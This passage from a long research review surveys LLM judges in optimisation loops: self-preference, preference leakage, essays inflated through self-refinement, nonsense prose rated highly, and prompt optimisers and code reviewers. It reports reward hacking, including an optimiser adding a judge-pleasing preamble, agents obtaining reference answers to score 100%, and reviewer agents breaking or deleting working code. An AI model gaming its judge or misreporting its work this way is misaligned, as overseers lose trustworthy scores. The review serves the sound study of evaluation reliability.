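| GPT-3.5, XSUM summaries | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
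| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The first row covers 59 articles for which GPT-5 rated GPT-4's summary worse than the rival's. GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 49.2%, which the original method would have reported as illegitimate self-preference, but it gave the stand-ins 67.0%. The difference is −17.8 points, a fall of 136% from the original figure (67.0/49.2). Falls of more than 100% can pull up an average such as the 89.6%, so an individual judge may keep more than a tenth of its measured bias, and Qwen2.5-32B keeps more than half.

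The result means that the news summaries no longer offer good evidence of self-preference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. The stand-ins came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. They may have lost to the rival more narrowly than GPT-4's summaries did, and GPT-5 may have misjudged some of them. Across all the datasets, the stand-ins won about as often as the judges they replaced, which suggests that the matching generally worked, but doesn't establish that it worked for these 59 summaries.

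The control also changes which judges look biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had compared the win rate a judge gives itself with the rate three other models give it. By this measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1, so larger models seemed less biased. But the table shows that the smallest model was guessing. Its answers usually lost to those of a 70-billion-parameter rival, so choosing at random gave it far more wins than its answers deserved.

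With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found a self-preference of 9.2 points in the 14B model and none in the 0.5B model. The two results are compatible because a larger model writes fewer losing answers, which limits its overall bias, but is more likely to favour the ones it does write.

### Self-preference that survives

In April 2026, Pombal and colleagues found strong self-preference in some newer judges, even when each criterion had a definite answer. Twelve judges read code and predicted whether it would pass individual tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted that its own code would pass 38% of the tests it had failed, compared with 1.9% for code from unrelated models.

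GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot because a strong model makes subtler mistakes, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5 still marked its own failures as passes between 5 and 12 times as often as the other model's. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the overall ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4.

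Part of the remaining gap may come from repeated misreading rather than self-preference. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing code, it may misread the problem the same way when judging that code. Another model that fails the same test may have made a different mistake, which GPT-5 can detect. Either way, the loop would let through the errors its generator is most likely to make.

Self-preference also varied between judges and tasks. On HealthBench, where the reference was a vote among five judges, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick was less lenient towards its own failures than towards other models'.

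Pombal and colleagues also tested the two proposed causes, self-recognition and familiarity, on the nine judges with open weights. When judges recognised code as their own, they were 1.9 times as likely to overlook a failure in it as one in an unrelated model's code. When they did not recognise their own code, they were less likely to overlook a failure in it (0.7 times). Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still about 1.5, so familiarity does not explain all of the bias in this test. The result supports Panickssery and colleagues' idea that recognition matters, though recognised and unrecognised code may also differ in other ways.

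### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students". *Preference leakage* is the extra favour a judge shows to students trained on its own answers.

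The leakage score compares two judges. If judge A gives its student a win rate of 60% and judge B gives the same student 40%, A's rate is 20% above the 50% average. The score averages this excess across the two judges' students. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen2.5-14B. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero. A score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased, because two judges with the same preferences would also score zero.

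Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the source of the training data. When a closely related model judged the students instead, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With older, less similar models from the same two companies, it was 2.8%. Switching to a newer version of the same judge may therefore leave some of the leakage.

When asked to identify their own students' writing, the judges did no better than guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. The students had evidently acquired distinctive writing patterns that affected the judges' verdicts, even though the judges could not use them to identify the author.

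Rewriting the answers to remove their style but keep their content cut the score between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. Chen and colleagues saw a similar result for self-preference. Rewriting both answers in the same style cut the measured bias of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7% to 7.2%.

### From a biased judge to a summarising loop

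If a newsroom generates 16 summaries of an article with one model and has the same model choose among them, self-preference in the strict sense cannot affect the choice, because all 16 have the same author. It can matter only when the candidates have different authors, for example when a model compares its own draft with an editor's correction. The model might then restore wording that the editor had good reason to change.

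A judge can prefer familiar text even when every candidate has the same author, because some summaries are more predictable to it than others. If it favours the predictable ones, each round of selection pushes the summaries in the same direction. The familiarity account therefore predicts that summaries will drift towards the judge's own style, whether or not the judge recognises the text. The evidence from chatbot answers makes this plausible for summaries but does not show how large the effect would be.

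Roytburg and colleagues' control cannot rule out this drift, because it removes any preference that extends equally to other models' writing. If GPT-4 favours a certain smooth news style, the stand-ins may share that style, and the control would then remove the preference from the result. In a loop, the preference would still shape the summaries. To predict drift, a developer needs to know which features the judge favours, even if it favours them equally in everyone's work.

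Other findings suggest only that the judge is weak. Qwen2.5-0.5B was about 50% likely to prefer a worse answer, whether the answer was its own or another model's, so in a loop it would mostly add noise rather than push summaries towards its own style. Another bias, such as one for length, could still determine the result.

Preference leakage suggests that a judge's influence also depends on how the loop uses it. Training students directly on a judge model's answers produced a leakage score of 23.6%, while training them on its choices between pairs of answers produced 5.2%. Giving a model four of the answers as examples in its prompt produced no leakage. The training methods differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But a summariser trained on a reviewer agent's rewritten summaries will probably pick up more of the reviewer's style than one trained only on the reviewer's choices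 between summaries.

None of these experiments tested whether news summaries stay faithful to the articles through repeated rounds of judging. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) comes closer, since it used reinforcement learning to train a model that summarises several documents together. Two of the researchers read 200 of the resulting summaries and found no sign that the model was repeating topic words to raise its reward. Their check would catch that kind of repetition but not an invented detail in a fluent summary.

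Rewarding faithfulness directly can create a different problem by encouraging irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a training method whose reward counts the claims in an answer that have supporting evidence, and found that the reward rose as the model added supported but irrelevant claims. Similarly, a news summary could be true to the article in every sentence but bury the main point among minor details. A reference measure for summaries therefore has to check for omissions and filler as well as false claims.

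## Essays revised on a judge's feedback, and nonsense that scores well

A personal essay, unlike a news summary, has no source article to check it against, so a judge's scores are usually compared with the opinions of human readers. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated revision, without any training, can drive a judge's scores away from those of human readers. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date.

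### Five rounds of revision

The researchers started with 23 human-written personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author. In each round, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and wrote comments. The author then used the scores and comments to rewrite the essay. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original.

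Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities rated the essays with the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so a rater couldn't reward an essay just for having changed. The researchers also had another copy of the model score each version without seeing the conversation between author and judge. This "offline" judge was a *held-out judge*, one that scores the outputs but never influences them.

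GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human raters agreed with GPT-3.5 that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their ratings on the other criteria stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. Most of the benefit seems to have come from GPT-3.5's first round of editing.

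GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings rose again towards the end. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though they compared only two models.

One of the GPT-3.5 essays shows how comments can steer a draft. The applicant describes leading a school choral speaking team whose members failed to turn up for practice. The judge scored the first four versions as follows:

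| Version | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Grammar and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First rewrite | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second rewrite | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third rewrite | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge's first comments called for more depth, better organisation and more vivid sensory description. The author responded mostly by swapping words, for example replacing "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me". The judge then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for detail from 5 to 8.

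Next, the judge's feedback was to explain how the experience had shaped the applicant's leadership. The author kept the original ending, a light aside about the team reaching the top three, but added two sentences after it about trust, motivation and collaboration. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite was identical to the second, but its detail score fell from 9 to 7 and the feedback was to add more details. Some of the variation in a single essay's scores is therefore noise.

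### The effect of a shared history

As the conversation grows, the author and the judge read more of the same text, and the instructions that separate their roles make up a smaller share of what each one reads. Pan and colleagues suspected that this would lead both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. To test this, they let each copy see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings for every essay and 460 rewritten essays per model.

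When one copy of GPT-3.5 wrote the essays and another judged them, the judge's scores diverged from human scores if both copies saw the same number of rounds. The gap was wider when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this, because the gap was clear even when both copies saw only one round. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the study could have missed a modest gap in the mixed settings.

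The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, although it was the same model reading the same essays. This complicates Pan and colleagues' explanation that author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are copies of one model. A weakness in the model should have inflated the offline judge's scores too. The inflation seems to have depended on the conversation as well as the finished text, unlike a preference for markdown or length.

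A developer could therefore have easily caught GPT-3.5's inflated scores by asking a fresh copy of the model to score the final drafts. It is less clear whether a judge from a different model family would have avoided the inflation, because the experiment always used the same model as writer and judge.

Pan and colleagues cite two related problems that other researchers found in revision loops in 2024. Wenda Xu and colleagues found that models' scores for their own output also became inflated over repeated rounds, as measured mostly by comparison with reference texts. Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model revise tweets to attract more engagement and found that the tweets became more toxic, although nobody had asked the model to optimise for toxicity.

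### From a rainy street to "cryptographic hash"

A fresh copy of the judge is a useful check only if the model judges writing well. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, directly tested how well OpenAI's models do this. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story from March 2026, describes the experiment.

Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then altered them step by step, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One begins, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10 and repeated the tests many times.

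The models ranged from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. They consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on.

Unlike the changes made in most of the bias tests described earlier, Heilig's destroy the content, so a sound judge should mark the extreme versions down. The milder versions are harder to interpret, because three bare sentences have little literary merit and adding some atmosphere may well improve them.

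Heilig wrote the variations himself, so the experiment does not show that a revision loop would produce such prose, only that the judge might not stop a loop that did. If scores rise at each step from plain scene to nonsense, a loop that keeps any higher-scoring draft would accept every step. Using a fresh copy of the judge would not prevent this, because the models overrated text they had no part in writing.

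Heilig also added nonsense to arguments, which sometimes raised the models' ratings and sometimes lowered them. Because the effect goes both ways, it need not push outputs in a common direction, but a loop that tries many drafts could still find and keep the additions that raise the rating.

Other evidence suggests that fancy vocabulary matters less in longer or better prose. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, damaged literary passages in different ways and had a model score the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered a passage's score by only 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.8 for losing its structure and 2.3 for losing its voice.

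The two findings can both be true. Moëll removed unusual words from passages that had other strengths, while Heilig added them to a scene that had almost nothing else to judge. A model may score mostly on structure and voice when a passage has them, and on vocabulary when it doesn't. If so, a loop that polishes prose one sentence at a time would be more likely to reward unusual words than one that judges whole chapters.

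### Did training teach GPT-5 to write this way?

Heilig's ratings are evidence about GPT-5 as a judge, but in August 2025 he also criticised it as a writer. He found its fiction full of incoherent imagery and argued that OpenAI had optimised the model to produce text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. In March 2026 he added that such effects could pass from one version to the next as companies use models to judge each other's output.

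The argument is plausible, but the ratings don't establish it. The same weights produce both GPT-5's stories and its ratings, so a preference from any source could show up in both. It might come from ornate fiction in the training data, or from human raters who liked a striking phrase. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to train the same model twice and change only the source of the reward, as Zhou did with school mathematics.

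A training experiment on stories makes Heilig's account more believable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model to write stories that a reward model scored highly, and added penalties as faults appeared. The first penalty, at step 10, was for dialogue that sounds dramatic but is contradictory or empty. At step 15 they added one for garbled mid-sentence fragments. Optimising stories against a learned score can therefore produce something like Heilig's nonsense within 15 steps, though this isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

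After Heilig published his first results, GPT also began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which led him to suspect that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. A model trained to recognise those phrases could still overrate new nonsense of the same kind, so anyone repeating the test needs new phrases each time.

### Whether people would do better

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that the effect can short-circuit a model's rational judgement. He doubted that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots and biases.

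Studies of creative writing partly support the comparison. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that people and models both rated creative text lower when it was labeled as AI-written, and that this bias was stronger in the models.

Human readers also disagree about what is wrong with model prose. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 101 people chose the definition of kitsch they agreed with most, then compared ten pairs of stories and picked the kitschier one in each pair. They picked GPT-4o's story in 59.5% of the 505 votes. People who had chosen an academic definition picked it far more often than chance, but results varied a lot by definition. A human panel may therefore miss a fault in model prose unless its instructions define what to look for.

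Neither study had people rate Heilig's sentences, which would be the most direct test of Shevlin's doubt. Even if individual readers were just as easy to impress, a revision loop would still be riskier with a model as its judge. Several people are likely to have somewhat different tastes, while a single model applies the same one to every draft, and the author model gets as many attempts as the developer allows. Shevlin also thinks the effect leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", such as journals that use language models to review submissions.

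### Whether revision makes prose more alike

Pan and colleagues measured the essays' quality but not their similarity. Their choral speaking essay suggests one way revision could make essays more alike. Its two added sentences, about building trust and encouraging collaboration, would fit almost any essay about leadership. If a judge's feedback always calls for deeper reflection, and the author always responds with a general lesson, 23 different essays could end with much the same paragraph.

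A similar habit appeared in the story-training experiment. At step 25, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* penalised stories that ran well past 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues, which had scored higher than more focused stories in the same group. A later penalty covered epilogues that only restate the theme. Training and revision are different loops, but both produced text that continued past its natural ending with an explanation of its meaning.

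Later work also gives some idea of which features are likely to converge. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose from a library of 200 constraints on a story. The models consistently put style ahead of events, characters and setting. Their style preferences were stable across models and instructions, while their content preferences differed from model to model. The models were choosing constraints rather than judging finished stories, but the result suggests that switching judges might change the plots more than the prose.

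Model prose may be fairly uniform before any judge sees it. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, describes recurring word patterns in model prose and notes earlier findings that it covers a much narrower range of meaning than human writing. When a model rewrites people's essays five times using a judge's comments, some of the resulting similarity could therefore come from the rewriting itself. A researcher could test this by having the same model rewrite the same essays five times without the comments, then comparing how similar the essays in each set have become.

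## Code review and contract analysis: rewriting prompts to please a judge

The loops in the previous section revised one essay at a time, while those in this section rewrite prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report from September, describes several months of running such loops in production. Nine of its ten test suites cover contracts and legal compliance, and the tenth covers software quality. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. All the agents and judges belong to one proprietary model family released in 2026.

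### Who proposes, grades and applies a change

The prompts being rewritten instruct agents that review contracts. In the compliance suites, an agent decides whether a clause breaks the client's rules, quotes the offending text and explains the problem. The scoring compares the decision and quotation with a human reviewer's. A judge then decides whether the agent's explanation means the same as the human's.

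In each round of the loop, an orchestrator, the only component that can use tools, first runs the agent on the test cases. A critic reads the failures and diagnoses their cause, but may not suggest new wording. An optimiser turns the diagnosis into a small patch to the prompt. If the patch passes some fixed checks, a reviewer agent called the Teacher grades its text on criteria including whether a new rule would hold on unseen cases. If the Teacher approves the patch, the orchestrator applies it, runs the agent again and keeps the patch if the pass rate on the training cases has not fallen.

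Wahi divided the work this way so that no component could both propose a change and apply it. The loop still contains two judges: one grades the agent's explanations, and the other, called the Teacher, grades patches. When the Teacher rejects a patch, the optimiser can try again up to three times, with the earlier objections kept in its memory. Wahi acknowledges that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be more likely to satisfy the Teacher.

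### The judge's preferred vocabulary

The judge that graded explanations gave too much weight to particular terms. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target that didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent's explanation was that the contractor could not control the target, while the human wrote that it belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

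The optimiser exploited this preference by changing the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's favoured terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

This is the clearest case so far of convergence on the judge's preferences. The preamble made the explanations more alike, while precision, the reference measure, stayed flat. But precision is the share of flagged defects that are real, so it doesn't directly measure explanation quality. The judge had also been failing some sound explanations, so the original 23.1% was probably too low. Blind human ratings of the explanations before and after the change would show whether the preamble helped readers.

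None of the ten suites has a number of cases that could produce both percentages, so they probably pool several suites or come from different sets of cases. In a follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats the episode as evidence that the loop exploited the judge, but not as a controlled estimate of how score and quality change as optimisation continues.

A loop can also make an agent worse even when the judge follows its instructions correctly. In one case, a data error labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent flagged the omission, but the judge followed the faulty label and marked the agent wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A less biased judge would have made the same mistake, because the error was in the labels.

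### Six rounds of repairing a lenient judge

Wahi ran a second loop to improve a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5. The judge tended to reward tidy code and overlook what would happen when the code ran. It gave one service 4 for robustness, although the service kept allocating memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The human expert gave it 1. An interface component with a similar leak got 4 overall from the judge and 2 from the expert. In a third repository, the code silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as "defensive".

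The loop rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. These are the results for all 54 repositories, with the number of exact matches worked out from the percentages:

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact agreement | Matches | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
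| 3 | Score limit for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewording the rubric did not improve agreement. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. A language model produces text one piece at a time, each depending on what came before, so the reasons can influence the score only if they come first. Otherwise, the model can only write reasons to fit the score it has already given.

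The sixth round produced five more matches than the fifth and three more than the original rubric. That is a small difference for a single run of each version, although the average error also fell. The order of output is easy to change and the explanation is plausible, so the result is worth testing on other models, but it doesn't establish how much a developer should expect to gain.

The reference scores are a further weakness because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 were scored by a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. For most of the suite, higher agreement therefore means that the judge's scores moved closer to another model's, which could happen if the judge picked up that model's scoring patterns.

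An earlier result shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. The judge reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54 with the same prompt. If its verdicts on the 15 stayed the same, it matched about 41% of the other 39. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. But if the tuning set was the 15 repositories that the engineers scored, as seems likely, the source of the labels changed too, and we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed.

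### Comments, variable names and unused code

The lenient judge missed serious defects in tidy code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether superficial changes alone could alter a judge's verdict. The researchers took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human solution to each. They removed all comments, then made six kinds of change that did not affect the program's behaviour.

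These are the results for GPT-4o on the Python programs. The last column is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong programs that the judge accepted.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
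| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Unused functions | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The misleading comment had the largest effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 percentage points. The judge only had to decide whether the program worked, though a human reviewer might also object to a comment that misdescribes the code. The "correct code" comment is more worrying in an optimisation loop, because the optimiser could easily add it to every program. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-positive rate on Java from 15.2% to 34.5%.

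Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the biases. A developer can strip comments from a program before passing it to the judge, which would deal with four of the six changes. Variable names and unused functions are harder to neutralise without altering the code the judge is supposed to assess.

All six judges in the experiment are now old, and newer ones accept far fewer wrong programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six current models in November on short Python and Java programs. Given a plain request for a verdict, the models accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs. This figure is not directly comparable with Moon and colleagues' results because the programs differed. Still, a judge that finds the bug needs to rely less on a comment. Farrag did not add misleading cues, so the test doesn't show whether the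 biases have disappeared.

### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Wahi mainly recommends taking the final decision away from the judge. Before the Teacher sees a patch, the orchestrator applies four fixed checks. A patch can normally add at most one example and make at most two edits. It may not tell the agent to use outside tools. The patched prompt must still be readable by the software and ask for the same output format. The Teacher cannot approve a patch that fails any of these checks.

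One early accident shows why the format check matters. An optimiser replaced the code judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing scores in the expected format. The software silently recorded a 3 for every missing score. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

In about fifty rounds, the fixed checks and repeat tests stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were patches that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) saw a similar drop with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small, older model. Adding generic rules to its prompt reduced its passes from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answers with citations. A patch that reads like good advice can still lower the pass rate,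 so the only way to tell whether it helps is to run the agent again.

Wahi also sets aside some cases before the first round and never changes the split. The models that propose and grade patches are never given these cases, and the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on them. In the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim that the improvement generalises. But there were only 19 held-out cases, so a gain of 10.5 points means that two more cases passed. Other holdouts had four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

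The last safeguard is a test case that no honest agent should pass. The idea came from a mistake in a reference answer, which treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. In some early runs, agents scored 100% because they had obtained the reference answers, and their passes on this case revealed it. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any pass. In the later paper, Wahi cautions that a pass does not prove cheating, since a scoring bug could also cause one.

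None of these safeguards would reliably have stopped the preamble full of favoured terms. Adding it is a short edit that needs no tools, and it helps on every case, so the held-out pass rate would rise along with the training pass rate. Wahi makes the more general point that new cases marked by the same judge can expose memorised answers but miss a shortcut that works on all of them. The Teacher might flag the preamble, but it is also a language model. Catching this kind of change requires a reference measure, such as the precision figure.

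### A prompt that really improved

Prompt optimisation against LLM judges can also produce real gains. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA, the prompt optimiser described in the first section, to improve an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent scored zero if its answer was wrong. Otherwise its score depended on its citations, and judges decided whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for choosing the best prompt and 500 for the final test, with no topic in more than one set.

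The winning prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the tasks used to select it but by only 0.079 on the final test, from 0.702 to 0.781. A developer who looked only at the selection tasks would have correctly concluded that the prompt raised the score, but would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. Two repeats of the whole optimisation gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

The researchers conclude that most of this gap came from choosing the luckiest of several prompts on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge. Hu and Tang measured the same kind of inflation without a judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions and answers, but the researchers found no benefit from memorisation. When they tested the prompt on those exact questions, its score rose by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics.

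The useful part of the prompt was its general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. A version with only these rules recovered about 57% of the gain on 100 tasks, but that result is uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

The final test used the same judges as the optimisation, so it could have missed a shortcut that worked on every topic. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, which was held out from the optimisation, score 12 of the test tasks. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original OpenAI judges. One of the researchers also checked citations without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the factual-support judge on 80% of them. Both checks are small, but they make it less likely that the prompt had merely adapted to the judges' preferences.

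Detailed feedback seems to have helped. The test score rose by an average of 0.075 when GEPA received separate comments on each criterion, but fell by an average of 0.021 when it received only an overall number. The separate comments identified broken links and unsupported claims. Each average covers just two runs.

Other optimisers produce more dubious prompts. *PrefPO* (2026) used a judge to look for instructions that seemed to game the evaluation. The judge flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an optimiser that also uses written criticism, and 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so some flags were probably false alarms.

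### Reviewer agents and hidden tests

Unlike contracts, code can be run, so developers can compare a reviewer agent's verdict with the results of hidden tests. In July 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues did this for 116 medium and hard programming problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, which could be the original draft.

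| Writer | Passed without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Part of the difference comes from the drafts, since GPT-5.5's left more failures to fix. Having to return a full program may also have encouraged unnecessary rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure and introduced an error. Xiang and colleagues read only a few such cases, but they suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure. If so, its reviews could make programs more alike as well as less reliable, though confirming that they become more alike would require measuring similarity.

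Review did not change which patches passed the tests in a small experiment on real software. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each other's patches for 12 GitHub issues. The model that wrote each patch then decided which comments to accept and could revise its work. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed the hidden tests before the review, and the same four passed after it. Because so few patches worked to begin with, the experiment is weak evidence about how often review breaks working code.

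Larger studies show that reviewers often object to code that works. Farrag found that reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The extra requests were still useful for buggy programs, since 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. But 35 of 121 fixes to programs that seemed correct failed the tests or did not run.

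Many of the reviewers' apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an initial check of the labels, and the reviewers had often named the real fault. With corrected labels, reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving a plain verdict and 5.9% when giving an explanation and a fix. A loop that used the original labels would have penalised reviewers for correct answers.

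An agent that expects to find a fault may change good code even without a specific complaint. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the new feature. When an external checker reported that there was nothing to fix, all three models left the code alone every time.

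Mistaken criticism has a similar effect. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents edited files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. When the agents first had to record which claims they had tested, the rate fell to between 23% and 50%.

A poor reviewer can look harmless when the generator ignores its criticism. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 mathematics problems and then review its own answers. It wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. In 15 of those cases it gave the same answer again, and in the other three it switched to a wrong one. A reviewer from another model family rejected only one correct answer, and accuracy rose from 52% to 64%. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was too lenient towards its own code, so using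 the same model as writer and reviewer can make reviews either too harsh or too lenient.

Even a correct rejection can lead to new faults. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents that failed a hidden check learned only that "verification failed" and got one chance to repair their work. This raised completion by 8 to 16 percentage points, but it also increased how often they broke something else by 3 to 9 points. Unlike a judge's opinion, the message was always true and gave the agents no stylistic preference to copy.

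*ExecuGraph* (2026), which describes a system for writing backend code, reaches much the same conclusion as Wahi about who should decide. During early development, a confidently wrong reviewer suppressed correct programs, so the reviewer can no longer block code. The system now runs the program and uses tests where it has them.

Human maintainers could supply a reference measure for qualities that tests miss, such as whether code will be easy to change later. But their decisions to accept or reject pull requests are hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests from coding agents by hand and concluded that the outcomes alone were not enough to assess the agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that automated agents already do a substantial part of the review of AI-written pull requests. A maintainer's approval may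 therefore partly reflect an automated reviewer's opinion, unless the maintainer reads the code without seeing the automated review.

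## Self-play on mathematics and code: more convincing wrong answers

A program can check the answer to a school mathematics problem without a judge, so these problems offer a clean test of whether a judge's approval still tracks correctness once a model trains on that approval. Zhou ran this test in July 2026 on small models from Qwen3, an open model family released in 2025. Zhou used self-play, in which one model supplies both the answers and the verdicts.

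### The hidden answer check

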